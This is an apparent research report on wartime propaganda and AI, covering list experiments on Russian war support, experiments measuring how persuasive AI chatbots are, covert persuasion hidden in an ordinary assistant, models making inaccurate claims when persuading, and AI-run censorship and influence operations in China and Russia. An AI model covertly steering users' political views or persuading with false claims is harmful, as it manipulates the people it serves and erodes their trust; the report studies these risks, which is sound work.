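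Researchers can use a list experiment to test whether fear affects what people say about a war. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus a statement of support for the war. Nobody has to reveal a view on the war, but the difference between the two averages estimates the share who support it. If people agree with an average of 2.0 statements on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, estimated support is 50 percent.

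Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub ran such an experiment online in April 2022 and published it as *Solid support or secret dissent?* When they asked directly, 68 percent of respondents said they supported the war. The list method put support at 53 percent. If these figures are right, about 15 percent of respondents claimed support they did not feel, but a small majority sincerely supported the war. The experiment may overstate the gap, because people tend to undercount when a list gets longer. Timothy Frye and colleagues, who have used list experiments to study Putin's popularity since 2015, gave a similar warning in 2023. An online sample also misses many older Russians, who watch the most television and support the war most.

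It is harder to show that television caused the sincere support. Russians who watch state television support the war more than those who do not, but people who support the war also choose to watch. Researchers cannot compare similar Russian towns with and without state television, since it reaches almost everyone. In *War on Screens*, Shirikov (2025) thinks propaganda may have contributed to Russians' acquiescence, but says researchers still do not systematically understand how the Kremlin used the media to guide opinion during the war.

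Experiments with news headlines give some idea of how the persuasion might work. In one published by PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, Russians believed 55 percent of true stories and 33 percent of false ones. They could tell true from false fairly well in both propaganda and neutral news, but they believed critical stories from independent media much less often. Scholars often describe citizens of autocracies as skilled at detecting manipulation. Shirikov (2023) argues that propaganda can still succeed because state media gain trust by confirming what the ruler's supporters already believe. On this account, Russian television mostly protects existing support by making outside criticism seem unreliable. This is much easier than converting opponents, and it would not show up as a high persuasion rate.

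### Propaganda that persuades nobody

Propaganda can help a ruler even when the audience doesn't believe it, because it shows how much power the state has. In Hafez al-Assad's Syria, official speakers praised the president as the country's "premier pharmacist". Lisa Wedeen argues in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) that few Syrians believed such claims, and that making people repeat them in public demonstrated the state's control.

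In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed university students in China about their compulsory political education. Students who had received more of this education were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better able to keep control and were less willing to protest. In later experiments, crude propaganda made people think worse of the government but still reduced their willingness to protest. Huang mainly measured what people said they would do, and Chinese students have good reasons to be careful when answering such questions.

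Propaganda can also hide how many people disagree. In a group of 100 people who all dislike the government, one might protest alone, another might join if one person were already protesting, another if two were, and so on up to 99. All 100 will protest if everyone can see the protest, but nobody will join the first protester if television hides the protest, even though no one's opinion of the government has changed. A state might therefore care about even a small public act of dissent. On 14 March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, walked on to the set of the main evening news with a poster telling viewers that they were being lied to. The protest lasted a few seconds, but it showed millions of people that someone inside state television opposed the war.

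A 2016 experiment in Hong Kong complicates this argument. Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their classmates planned to join an anti-authoritarian march. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, apparently because they felt less needed. Hiding dissent could therefore sometimes encourage committed activists. Hiding dissent probably helps a ruler more where protest is dangerous, because a larger crowd makes each protester safer.

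Rwanda offers some evidence that mass media can coordinate people as well as persuade them. The 2012 version of Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* sets out a model in which broadcasts increase violence partly by helping people act together. In the data from the 2014 version, militia violence rose sharply only in villages where a large share of the area had reception. One would expect this if people were more willing to attack when they knew many others had heard the same call. The estimates at each level of reception are imprecise, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

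### What a monopoly of channels adds

A state that controls all the main channels can keep opposing messages from reaching voters as well as broadcast its own. In the Russian parliamentary election of 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three-quarters of the population. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares areas that could and could not receive NTV and estimates that the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. The effect was largest among people who knew less about politics and used fewer other sources. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV.

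The persuasion rate helps show how much a government gains by closing a rival channel. Suppose that half of voters support the government, and that a state channel and an independent channel each reach 60 percent of the public with a persuasion rate of 10 percent. The state channel wins over 3 percent of voters (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1), the independent channel wins over 3 percent the other way, and the two cancel out. If the government closes the independent channel, it gains three points without improving its own broadcasts. To gain as much with the rival still on air, it would have to double its persuasion rate to 20 percent. The example leaves out people who watch both channels and assumes that the two are equally credible.

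A monopoly also reaches people who would not have chosen to watch, and it removes opponents who would show dissenting viewers that others share their views. Fox News had none of these advantages in 2000, since it competed with several larger broadcasters. Its persuasion rate of 11.6 percent is therefore probably a poor guide to how persuasive a station without competitors could be.

The advantage shrinks as people find other sources. Russian television has almost no competition on the airwaves but has lost about a fifth of the people who relied on it, and trust in Ukraine's United News has roughly halved. A wartime government today would need to control messaging apps and websites as well as television to get a monopoly like the one the Nazis acquired with the radio network in 1933. That control would let it gain a good deal from ordinary propaganda. A government without it would depend much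 more on the quality of its messages, which an AI persuasion system could help improve.

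## How persuasive AI systems are, and for how long

In experiments, a few minutes of text conversation with a recent AI model typically moves people's stated political opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. That is more than campaign advertisements or skilled human persuaders achieve, but most of the change fades within months. When people used an AI assistant for ordinary tasks, instructing the model to persuade them quietly had almost no effect. A wartime government's AI persuasion system would therefore probably be limited more by how often people talk to it than by how persuasive it is.

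In most of the experiments, a participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chats with a model that researchers have told to argue for or against it, and then rates the statement again. A control group chats about something harmless. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a tenth of the people moved by 100, so the effect differs from the persuasion rate. Some researchers instead report the share of people who end up on the side the model argued for, which can give larger numbers.

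### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest tests. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers then measured how much various changes to the model added to the effect.

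| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The extra training used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Models the size of Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop, so a poor government or a small party could afford one.

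Ordinary training by the companies can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released about seven months apart differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, although they were the same size. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

The small gain from personal information is surprising, given the public attention to targeted political messages. The models were given each person's opinion, the reasons the person gave for it and, in some tests, nine facts such as age and party. A military influence unit with intelligence files would know more. Still, the result suggests that such files would help a unit choose whom to contact more than they would help it persuade people.

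Conversation was also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one in their American studies. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that written messages alone changed attitudes in three experiments with 4,829 people, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, summarise an older study in which 43.5 percent of people agreed with a claim after reading propaganda written by GPT-3, compared with 24.4 percent of a control group. That is a persuasion rate of about 25 percent, but everyone in the first group was given the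 text to read.

A written message is perhaps a third less persuasive than a conversation with a chatbot, but it reaches people who would never agree to chat. A state that already controls television and popular news channels might therefore persuade more people with AI-written messages than with a chatbot.

### Voters in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested models on voters before national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. David Rand, who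 worked on the experiment, described the shift to Scientific American as "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, before and after the conversation.

| Country | Model supported | Rise in the candidate's vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 2.1 |
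| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 1.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 5.0 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 7.2 |

These are before-and-after changes, not comparisons with a control group. In Poland, people whose model supported Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people whose model supported his rival, Karol Nawrocki. The corresponding gap for Nawrocki was 6.3 points. Each Polish figure combines one model's push towards a candidate with the other model's push away from him, so it overstates what either model did alone.

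American voters changed their views least, probably because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris. The largest shift, in double digits, came in a test with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few voters had firm views. If this pattern holds in wartime, an AI persuasion system would do little to change opinions of a well-known leader. It might do much more to change opinions on a technical matter, such as who appoints a broadcasting regulator or how long an emergency power lasts. Few voters follow such laws, which can matter a great deal to democracy.

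The American conversations also made the candidate's own supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote. People who were already certain to vote hardly changed.

### Against advertisements, canvassers and champion debaters

In early comparisons, AI was no more persuasive than human campaigning. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chat with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

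That changed with newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025, measuring the share of people who supported the model's side. Conversations in favor of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that state residents pay raised that share by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. Conversations opposing a higher minimum wage raised it by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault blanked the advertisement, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from their earlier study. Of the four models tested in November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok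 4 at 11.8.

The advertisements lasted at most a minute, while the chats contained a median of more than 600 words from the model, so people spent much more time with the AI. Campaigns buy advertisements because viewers will sit through 30 seconds, so for some purposes it would be fairer to compare points per minute, which might well favour the advertisements.

Human persuaders are a closer comparison because they also hold conversations. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to steer quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the same. Quiz-takers followed the model about 68 percent of the time and the humans about 60 percent. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and quiz answers are easier to shift than political views.

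*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems. The study included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy, and recruited much stronger human opponents for the AI, the best of whom could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
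| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Of these, 43 were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount. No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among people who had opposed the persuader's position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

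The advantage also held when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had long raised funds for the charity.

Getting people to act may take different skills from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people to sign real petitions without revealing that purpose. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this earlier work showed that models can prompt such actions, but that a model's effect on opinions can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. This matters because, as the Rwandan radio study showed, getting a small number of people to act can do more damage than shifting average opinion.

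Models have improved less at persuasion than at many other tasks. In the British experiments of 2025, the best unmodified model had an effect of 11.8 points. In the 2026 contest, the AI's average effect was about 13 to 14 points. The issues and control groups differed, so the comparison is rough, but the increase looks modest. There may be a limit to how far a stranger's arguments can change someone's views in ten minutes.

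### Many claims, some of them false

The AI's advantage over humans seems to come largely from the number of factual claims it can make. In the 2025 tests, Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations and found that each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Telling the model to use facts was more persuasive than telling it to use stories, moral appeals or the patient listening that canvassers learn.

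Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in the 2026 contest by making the AI write short replies at human speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the restrictions, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their enjoyment of the conversation fell only about half as much. The AI's speed would give it less of an advantage where people read only a sentence or two.

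Fact-checking rated 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 conversations as accurate overall, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. With every persuasive feature combined, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

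False claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models more likely make false claims because they have to produce many claims and run short of accurate ones that help their case. Lin and colleagues found that telling the model to avoid facts cut the rise in Poilievre's vote from 7.2 points to 2.5. Accurate claims can also mislead by omission, as one researcher points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

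Listeners' own judgment offered little protection against false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

In the American benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to rely on information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their analysis of 4,790 conversations, named sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. Urging people to do something, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so a model may have urged action because the person was already changing their mind. Making factual claims is probably one effective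 method among several, and the best method depends on the model.

### What is left after weeks and months

Researchers have followed up on their participants at different intervals:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, GPT-4o, 2025 | One month | 36 to 42% |
| American election, 2024 | One month | About a third |
| British policy issues, several models, 2026 | Five to ten months | 14%, from 12.9 to 1.9 points |
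| The same, human persuaders | Five to ten months | 5%, from 7.3 to 0.4 points |
| Donations to Save the Children, 2026 | About four and a half months | None detectable |

A change that is still measurable after ten months is probably real, because people who only wanted to please the researchers would have had no reason to keep it up. Still, the decline is steep. If the change shrank to 40 percent of its size every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, so the 14 percent that remained suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer. These figures come from different models and issues, though, and not everyone returned for the later surveys.

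Timing would matter to a ruler because a persuasive conversation in the week before a vote keeps nearly all its effect until people vote, while one in the first months of a long war loses most of its effect before the first postwar election.

### Knowing the speaker's purpose, and hearing the other side

Knowing that a message comes from an AI seems to do little to reduce its persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research had not found AI labels to make messages less persuasive. Participants in the election experiments also shifted their views even though they knew, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, that the AI would try to persuade them.

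Explaining how a model can mislead people makes it less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants, in a few sentences before the conversation, that people can instruct a model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning cut opinion change by about 48 percent and did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. Telling participants which side the model would argue, in addition to the warning, added no significant protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a related result for ChatGPT, which was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

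A chatbot that a government ran openly would have both problems, because people would know who ran it and why. This is a reason to expect much smaller effects than in the experiments, at least among people who distrust the government. A government could also warn citizens not to trust enemy or opposition chatbots while presenting its own as a neutral information service.

Shopping experiments suggest that disclosing an AI model's intent to persuade does not always protect people. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose a free e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an AI model tried to sell those titles, 61 percent of people chose one, compared with 22 percent of those who used a search engine that ranked them near the top. Labels and an open warning reduced the 61 percent only to 56, not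 a statistically significant drop. When the researchers told the model to hide its purpose, 41 percent chose a sponsored book, and on average people correctly identified less than a tenth of the promoted titles. Most people have no loyalty to a particular e-book, so disclosure may protect people only when they already have an opinion.

In most of the persuasion experiments, a person hears one AI model argue one side, hears no opposing case, and then answers a survey. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) found that two opposing political arguments of similar strength largely cancelled each other out. An equally skilled AI model arguing the other side should likewise offset most of the first model's effect. The effects above are therefore closest to what a persuader could achieve without opposition, which is the condition a wartime censor tries to create.

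### Persuasion hidden in an ordinary assistant

A company or government that controlled a popular assistant could slip political arguments into people's everyday conversations with it, without asking them to debate politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

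Participants used the researchers' own chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, as in most earlier studies.

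The single open conversation raised support for the model's side by 21 percentage points. The estimated increase after eight weeks of hidden persuasion was about 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But a more sensitive index of three questions showed a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

Lack of exposure explains part of the failure. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through. But even among people who received at least one argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, which fits the idea that persuasion needs many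 claims.

Users of the persuasive chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users could lose customers, but a government that banned foreign assistants would worry less about this.

Velez and colleagues deliberately made their instruction mild. A state could go further by training the model, slanting the sources it searches, or doing both on many subjects at once. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it. The effect was about half that of the open conversation on basic income, and about 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when people are already talking about the subject.

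### The effect on a whole public

To turn an effect on one person into an effect on the public, multiply it by the share of people reached and the share of the effect that lasts:

effect on the public = share reached × effect per person × share retained

Suppose a system reaches 20 percent of the public and moves each person it reaches by 5 points. That is about half the average effect in the British experiments of 2025, a reduction that allows for a distracted or suspicious audience. If 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, the average opinion across the public will have moved by 0.4 points (0.2 × 5 × 0.4), or by 1.2 points if the system reaches 60 percent. If 14 percent remains after ten months, the shifts are 0.14 and 0.42 points.

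If a shift of 1.2 points on the scale meant that 1.2% of voters switched sides, the margin would change by 2.4 percentage points, slightly less than the margin in Turkey's 2017 referendum. This overstates the effect on votes, because many people who move 5 points on a scale do not change their vote.

Broadcasts can reach a large share of the public more easily than conversations can. If an AI-written message had two-thirds of the effect of a conversation and faded equally fast, sending it to 60 percent of the public would move opinion by 0.8 points, twice as much as holding conversations with 20 percent.

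Repetition could add to this. Suppose each person reached has one persuasive conversation a month, each conversation adds 5 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. Just before each new conversation, the effect approaches 3.3 points per person reached (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.064, and so on). At 60 percent reach, that is 2 points across the public. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. In the hidden-persuasion experiment, the third of participants with the most openings for the subject had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any further. Nobody has yet tested months of full-length conversations on the same subject.

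A state that censors replies gains in the same way as one that closes a rival television channel. Shutting down an equally persuasive opposition system that reached 30 percent of people would be worth 0.6 points after a month. Censorship may also make the effect of the state's own messages last longer. Researchers do not know how much of the fading comes from forgetting and how much from hearing counterarguments. Suppose the state's system reaches 60 percent of people. If all the fading came from forgetting, 1.2 points would remain after a month with or without censorship. If it all came from counterarguments, complete censorship would preserve the full 3-point effect. An experiment could narrow this range by sending some participants opposing messages in the month after they are persuaded and asking others to avoid political news.

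### Paid participants and a public at war

People in these experiments are paid to sit through an argument, and most live in countries at peace. Persuasion would be harder during a war for several reasons. People care more about an invasion than about zoning rules or basic income, and they usually already have a view of their leaders. The small effects found in American elections are probably a better guide to opinions on the war itself than the large effects found on obscure policies. Citizens also know that their government wants to keep morale up, which works somewhat like a warning. Families who have lost a relative or whose electricity is out can also weigh arguments against their own evidence of how the war is going.

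Other differences would help the government. People under attack look for information constantly, so they would give an assistant more chances to persuade them. In the hidden-persuasion experiment, questions about the war in Iran made up only 0.7 percent of conversations, but that was more than abortion and immigration combined. Ukrainians would presumably ask about their war far more often than American voters asked about Iran. Censorship would also help an assistant that persuades by making many claims. Participants in peacetime already struggled to spot false claims, and people whose government also controls the news would have fewer ways to check them. They might also welcome a fast, confident answer when official statements are slow or vague.

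Persuasion would also be harder to measure in wartime. British participants have no reason to fear answering questions about housing honestly, but Russian respondents seem to have overstated their support for the war when asked directly. If a chatbot taught people what was safe to say, it could look persuasive in such a survey without changing anyone's mind.

An independent pollster in a country such as Ukraine could test much of this. It could offer a random half of its panel a chatbot that answers questions about a current dispute, such as whether the United News broadcast should continue. Users would be told that the chatbot argues one side, and half of them would get arguments for the broadcast and half against. The pollster would count how many people used the chatbot, then compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not, after one month and again after six. List experiments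 would show whether people were hiding their views. Based on the precision of the hidden-persuasion study, reliably detecting a shift of 1.2 percentage points would take roughly 26,000 people, many times the size of an ordinary opinion poll.

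## AI in place of censors, writers and broadcasters

Besides persuading the public, a wartime information office has to read what people publish, write and translate the official version of events, and decide what the news will leave out. Rulers have needed thousands of willing people to do the work, any of whom could refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. AI can now do much of this work, so it could make rulers less dependent on people's cooperation even if its effect on public opinion stays small.

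### What reluctant staff have and have not stopped

Russia's Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that posted political comments under false names, employed 400 people on its campaign around the 2016 American election. They published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The company had earlier written mostly for Russians. In early 2015 Lyudmila Savchuk took a job there to expose it and passed its internal instructions to newspapers. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used emails leaked from a Chinese district propaganda office in 2014 to estimate that officials across the country wrote about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary citizens.

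Neither leak ended the work, because a ruler can easily replace low-paid comment writers. Refusal has mattered more when a leader needed particular people at a particular moment. Canadian officers questioned the 2020 plan to influence the public, and their command dropped it within a month. In South Korea in December 2024, nobody cut power to the critical newsrooms. AI would weaken this check most if it replaced commanders, engineers and senior editors, but so far it has mainly taken over the work of junior staff.

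### Reading and classifying what people post

A censor who deals only with the press hardly needs AI. Israel's censor received 17,176 items in 2025, or about 47 a day, few enough for a small office to read. But much of what people now see of a war comes from civilians' phones, and the Israeli army could only ask civilians not to post where missiles had landed. Software that checked every post before it appeared would let a state apply prior censorship to the whole public.

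China comes closest to this. Its law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies do the censoring. AI now does much of that work, as Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the study.

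Baidu, best known for its search engine, sells a typical system to other companies. A model scans text, pictures, sound and live video as users upload them and estimates how likely each item is to break the rules. The system blocks the clearest cases, slows the spread of others and sends the doubtful ones to human reviewers, who handle satire, coded language and anything else that depends on context. Baidu says it uses the reviewers' decisions to train the model further.

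Chinese companies still advertise for these reviewers. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 advertisements from 2025, in which employers asked for qualities such as "political acumen". The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low for office work in a large Chinese city. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI has not replaced human censors, though they expect fewer to be needed.

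An example with invented numbers helps explain why a few people remain. Suppose a country's citizens post ten million messages a day and one in a thousand breaks the censor's rules. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each message can read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take about 3,500 people. If a model reads the messages first, catches 95 percent of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it flags about 109,000 a day, of which only 9,500 break the rules. Thirty-eight reviewers could check all the flagged messages.

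A ruler who did not mind mistakes could dismiss the 38 people as well, which would mean deleting about 100,000 harmless messages a day. A better model, which wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, would reduce that to 10,000. In either case, censorship would take at most a few dozen people, whom a ruler can choose for their loyalty, instead of thousands, some of whom would probably object to the work.

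China built this system in peacetime and directs it at its own public. The state is also paying for models that can monitor speech in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because companies see little profit in languages with few speakers.

### Writing and translating

The Russian-linked website DC Weekly switched to AI almost overnight, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare real propaganda before and after. The site posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists and hid fake stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, among thousands of articles taken from other outlets. Until September 2023 it copied those articles nearly word for word. From 20 September its operators used an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November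 2023.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier months. It covered a wider range of subjects because the model could translate Russian state media and give mainstream news a cynical tone. The model also scored stories for importance, which probably helped the operators choose among them.

Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine that the site had published before and after the switch to AI. Both sets persuaded readers. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore seems to have let the operators publish more articles of about the same quality. However, the operators may have changed other things at the same time, and the site's output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch.

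Most of the extra articles were filler that made the site look real. Its biggest known success was one invented story, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Publishing more filler does not guarantee more such successes.

The software also left notes about the operators' instructions in some articles, including one explaining that the text favoured Republicans and Donald Trump. These mistakes helped the researchers date the switch and work out what the operators wanted. A human writer would have been less likely to make such a mistake, but more likely to tell a journalist about the instructions.

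DC Weekly targeted American readers, so it is a foreign operation and not a case of domestic repurposing, but a wartime government could use the same method at home. People learn to discount a single official programme, a problem that Ukraine's United News has not solved. A state that had merged its channels could restore the appearance of variety with dozens of AI-written news sites, each with its own name and style.

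However, domestic political users do not always hide their use of AI. A separate study with a similar title, *Generative Propaganda*, drew on interviews in Taiwan and India. It found that Indian influencers and political consultants mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

### Talking to people one at a time

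Governments have rarely been able to talk to citizens individually, because it takes too many people. In a country of 40 million adults, holding a nine-minute conversation with 60 percent of them every month would take 3.6 million hours a month, the work of about 22,500 full-time canvassers. The 75,000 American volunteers who gave talks during the First World War spoke to whole audiences. If each AI conversation cost three cents in computing, the same programme would cost about $720,000 a month.

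The best-known evidence that a company has tried to build something like this comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2010. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) reports that Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of the university revealed nearly 400 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents in August 2025. The documents describe a system called GoPro that combines social media monitoring with AI-written posts. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that GoLaxy designed fake online personas to win the trust of the people they contacted.

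According to the AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy* entry, the firm reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law, and used fake Facebook accounts in 2022 and 2023 to spread praise for China's strict Covid policy. China blocks Facebook on the mainland, so the audience for the Covid posts was probably elsewhere. The Hong Kong work came closest to targeting China's own public.

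GoLaxy denies working for any government agency on Hong Kong or Taiwan, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. The documents include sales pitches, which may describe what GoLaxy hoped to sell rather than what it could do. The documents show intent and some activity, but not that the invented characters changed anyone's mind.

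A case from 2026 suggests that these operations still need many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who regularly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". The operations' targets included critics of the government in China and abroad. VPN Central's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*, a summary of the case, reports that the operations involved hundreds of operators, thousands of fake accounts and more than 300 platforms. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called them "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

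OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that the users it had banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. By the following summer, some were automating more of the work. One operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to accounts and managing replies on several platforms. These reports cover only people caught misusing OpenAI's products, so a state agency running its own model would not appear in them.

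### The assistant that people ask for news

Television viewers can compare one channel's broadcasts with another's. But when someone asks an AI assistant about the war, the answer is private, so journalists and opposition politicians cannot easily monitor it. Whoever controls a popular assistant therefore does some of the work of both an editor and a censor.

A 2025 Chinese national standard, described by Ryan and colleagues, requires developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and their model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. The rules forbid subversion of state power, among other things. Chinese models used to decline to answer questions on many sensitive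 subjects, which showed users that something was missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes how models that interpret pictures have shifted from refusing to answer to presenting the subject in the state's terms.

A government can also influence foreign models that it does not regulate, because developers train them on internet text and state media publish a great deal of it for free. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran six studies of this effect. They found text from China's state-coordinated media in widely used training data, and showed that training an open model on more of it made the model answer more favourably about China's leaders. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China when asked in Chinese than in English. Across countries,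 models gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of places with less press freedom.

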